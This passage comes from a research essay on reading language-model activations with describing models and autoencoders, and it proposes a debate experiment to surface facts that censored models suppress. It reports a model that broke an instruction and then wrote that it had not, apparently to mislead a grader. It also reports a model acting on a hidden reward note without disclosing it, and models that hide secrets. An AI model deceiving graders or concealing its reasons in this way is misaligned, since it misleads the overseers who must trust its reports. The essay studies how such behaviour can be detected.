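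The second model may answer from its own knowledge. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found good reason to worry about this. On standard tests with a Llama model, the better of two description methods was right 64% of the time on average. The same model was right equally often when it saw the original text but no activations, so a high score on those tests didn't show that it had got any information from the other model's activations.

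They then taught a model about 200 invented people with made-up tastes and backgrounds, and asked a describing model about them, but it got nothing right. A simple probe on the same activations reached 25%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the information was there but the describing model failed to report it. In a related test, the facts about each person contradicted what the person's name suggested. The describing model was better at giving the answer that fitted the name than the answer the first model had learned.

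Wider training partly answers this criticism. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained describing models on about a million examples, including questions about hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after a passage. The describing models never saw activations from a model with a planted secret. On a test with invented people, open models gave the right answer about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without the training. A 14% success rate is still low, but the describing models couldn't have known the facts about these people beforehand.

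Karvonen and colleagues also tested their method on the secret-keeping models from Cywiński and colleagues. The method found the coded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used activations, and the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4%. It used a single question, while the earlier methods needed a procedure designed for each secret. A serious weakness is that the describing model often guesses wrong and gives no sign that its answer is uncertain.

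A describing model can also learn to leave things out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) made their own word-game models and trained a describing model on the activations of each one, expecting it to specialize in reading that model's secret. In the clearest case, a describing model trained only on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret.

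A probe could still find the word in the describing model's own activations, so the model represented the word but failed to report it. One plausible explanation is that the model learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training, whatever the question was. This suggests a risk in letting debaters read each other's activations, since a debater trained for a long time on its opponent's activations might become worse at detecting what the opponent always hides.

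In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations and another to rebuild the activations from the description alone. More accurate reconstructions earned a higher reward, so the training did not need questions with known answers.

In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added a line to the program saying it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which its output never mentioned. In another experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a hidden note promised a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but descriptions of its activations did mention it.

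The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the edited text back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model became much more likely to give an odd number. This is better evidence than a plausible description alone, because it suggests that the description reflected something the model was using. However, the descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model has just read. The researchers trust general themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur in several descriptions.

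Researchers can also read what a model writes while it reasons, but the UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### A debate between two censored copies

Neither Cywiński and colleagues nor Casademunt and colleagues list debate among their methods. Their models would make a direct test possible, and it could run as follows:

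1. Select facts that a censored model denies or omits in most direct answers but states under some other method, such as honesty training.
2. For each fact, write a true statement and the false one that the model usually gives. One might say that schools in Xinjiang have restricted the Uyghur language, and the other that the government has always protected it.
3. Have two copies of the model defend the two statements before a judge who doesn't know which is true.
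4. Put the same pair of statements to the model in other ways. Ask it directly which is true, ask it to classify each statement as if another model had written it, and score both with a probe.
5. Compare how often each method picks the true statement. Separately, count the suppressed facts that appear in the debate but not in the direct answers.

The last two counts could give different results, because a debater might state the fact and fail to convince the judge, or the judge might pick the right side because the other debater argued badly. Only the count of facts would show whether debate brought out something the model had been suppressing, and the judge's accuracy would be needed to tell whether anyone could use it.

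Finding an uninformed judge would take some care, since most language models know about Tiananmen. Human judges could answer the questions beforehand, and the researchers could leave out any the judges already knew. Running the debates with and without a reference library would show how much the result depends on the judge being able to check the debaters' claims.

Direct questioning should get as many attempts as the debaters get speeches. If a model states a fact in 5% of its direct answers, six independent attempts will produce it at least once in

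$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%$$

of cases. A debate with six speeches would have to do better than that before the opposition between the debaters could take any credit.

Assigning sides forces one copy to argue for the suppressed fact, so a second version should let each copy choose its own answer. The researchers could run this version before and after training the debaters to win, ideally starting the training on uncensored subjects, to see whether a general habit of exposing falsehoods carries over to censored ones.

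Debate may help even without such training. Developers usually train a model to censor when it is answering a user as an assistant, so giving it a different role might weaken the suppression. This is a conjecture, but it is supported by Casademunt and colleagues, who found that their models revealed much more when the text called for an unbiased speaker instead of the usual assistant. The smaller model was also far better at judging an answer presented as someone else's, which is close to what a debater does when criticising its opponent.

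Other evidence counts against it, because a new role is evidently not enough by itself. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked very well on two of the three planted secrets, but it made the Qwen3 models reveal less. The larger model stated 54% of the facts with this method, down from 69% with ordinary questions, and what it wrote was almost always still censored.

If debate did bring out more facts, the cause might be the role of debater rather than the reward for winning. To test this, researchers could tell a single copy to argue for the true statement in the style of a debater, with no opponent and no reward. If it disclosed as much as a copy in a real debate, they could get the same facts by asking one model to play a debater.
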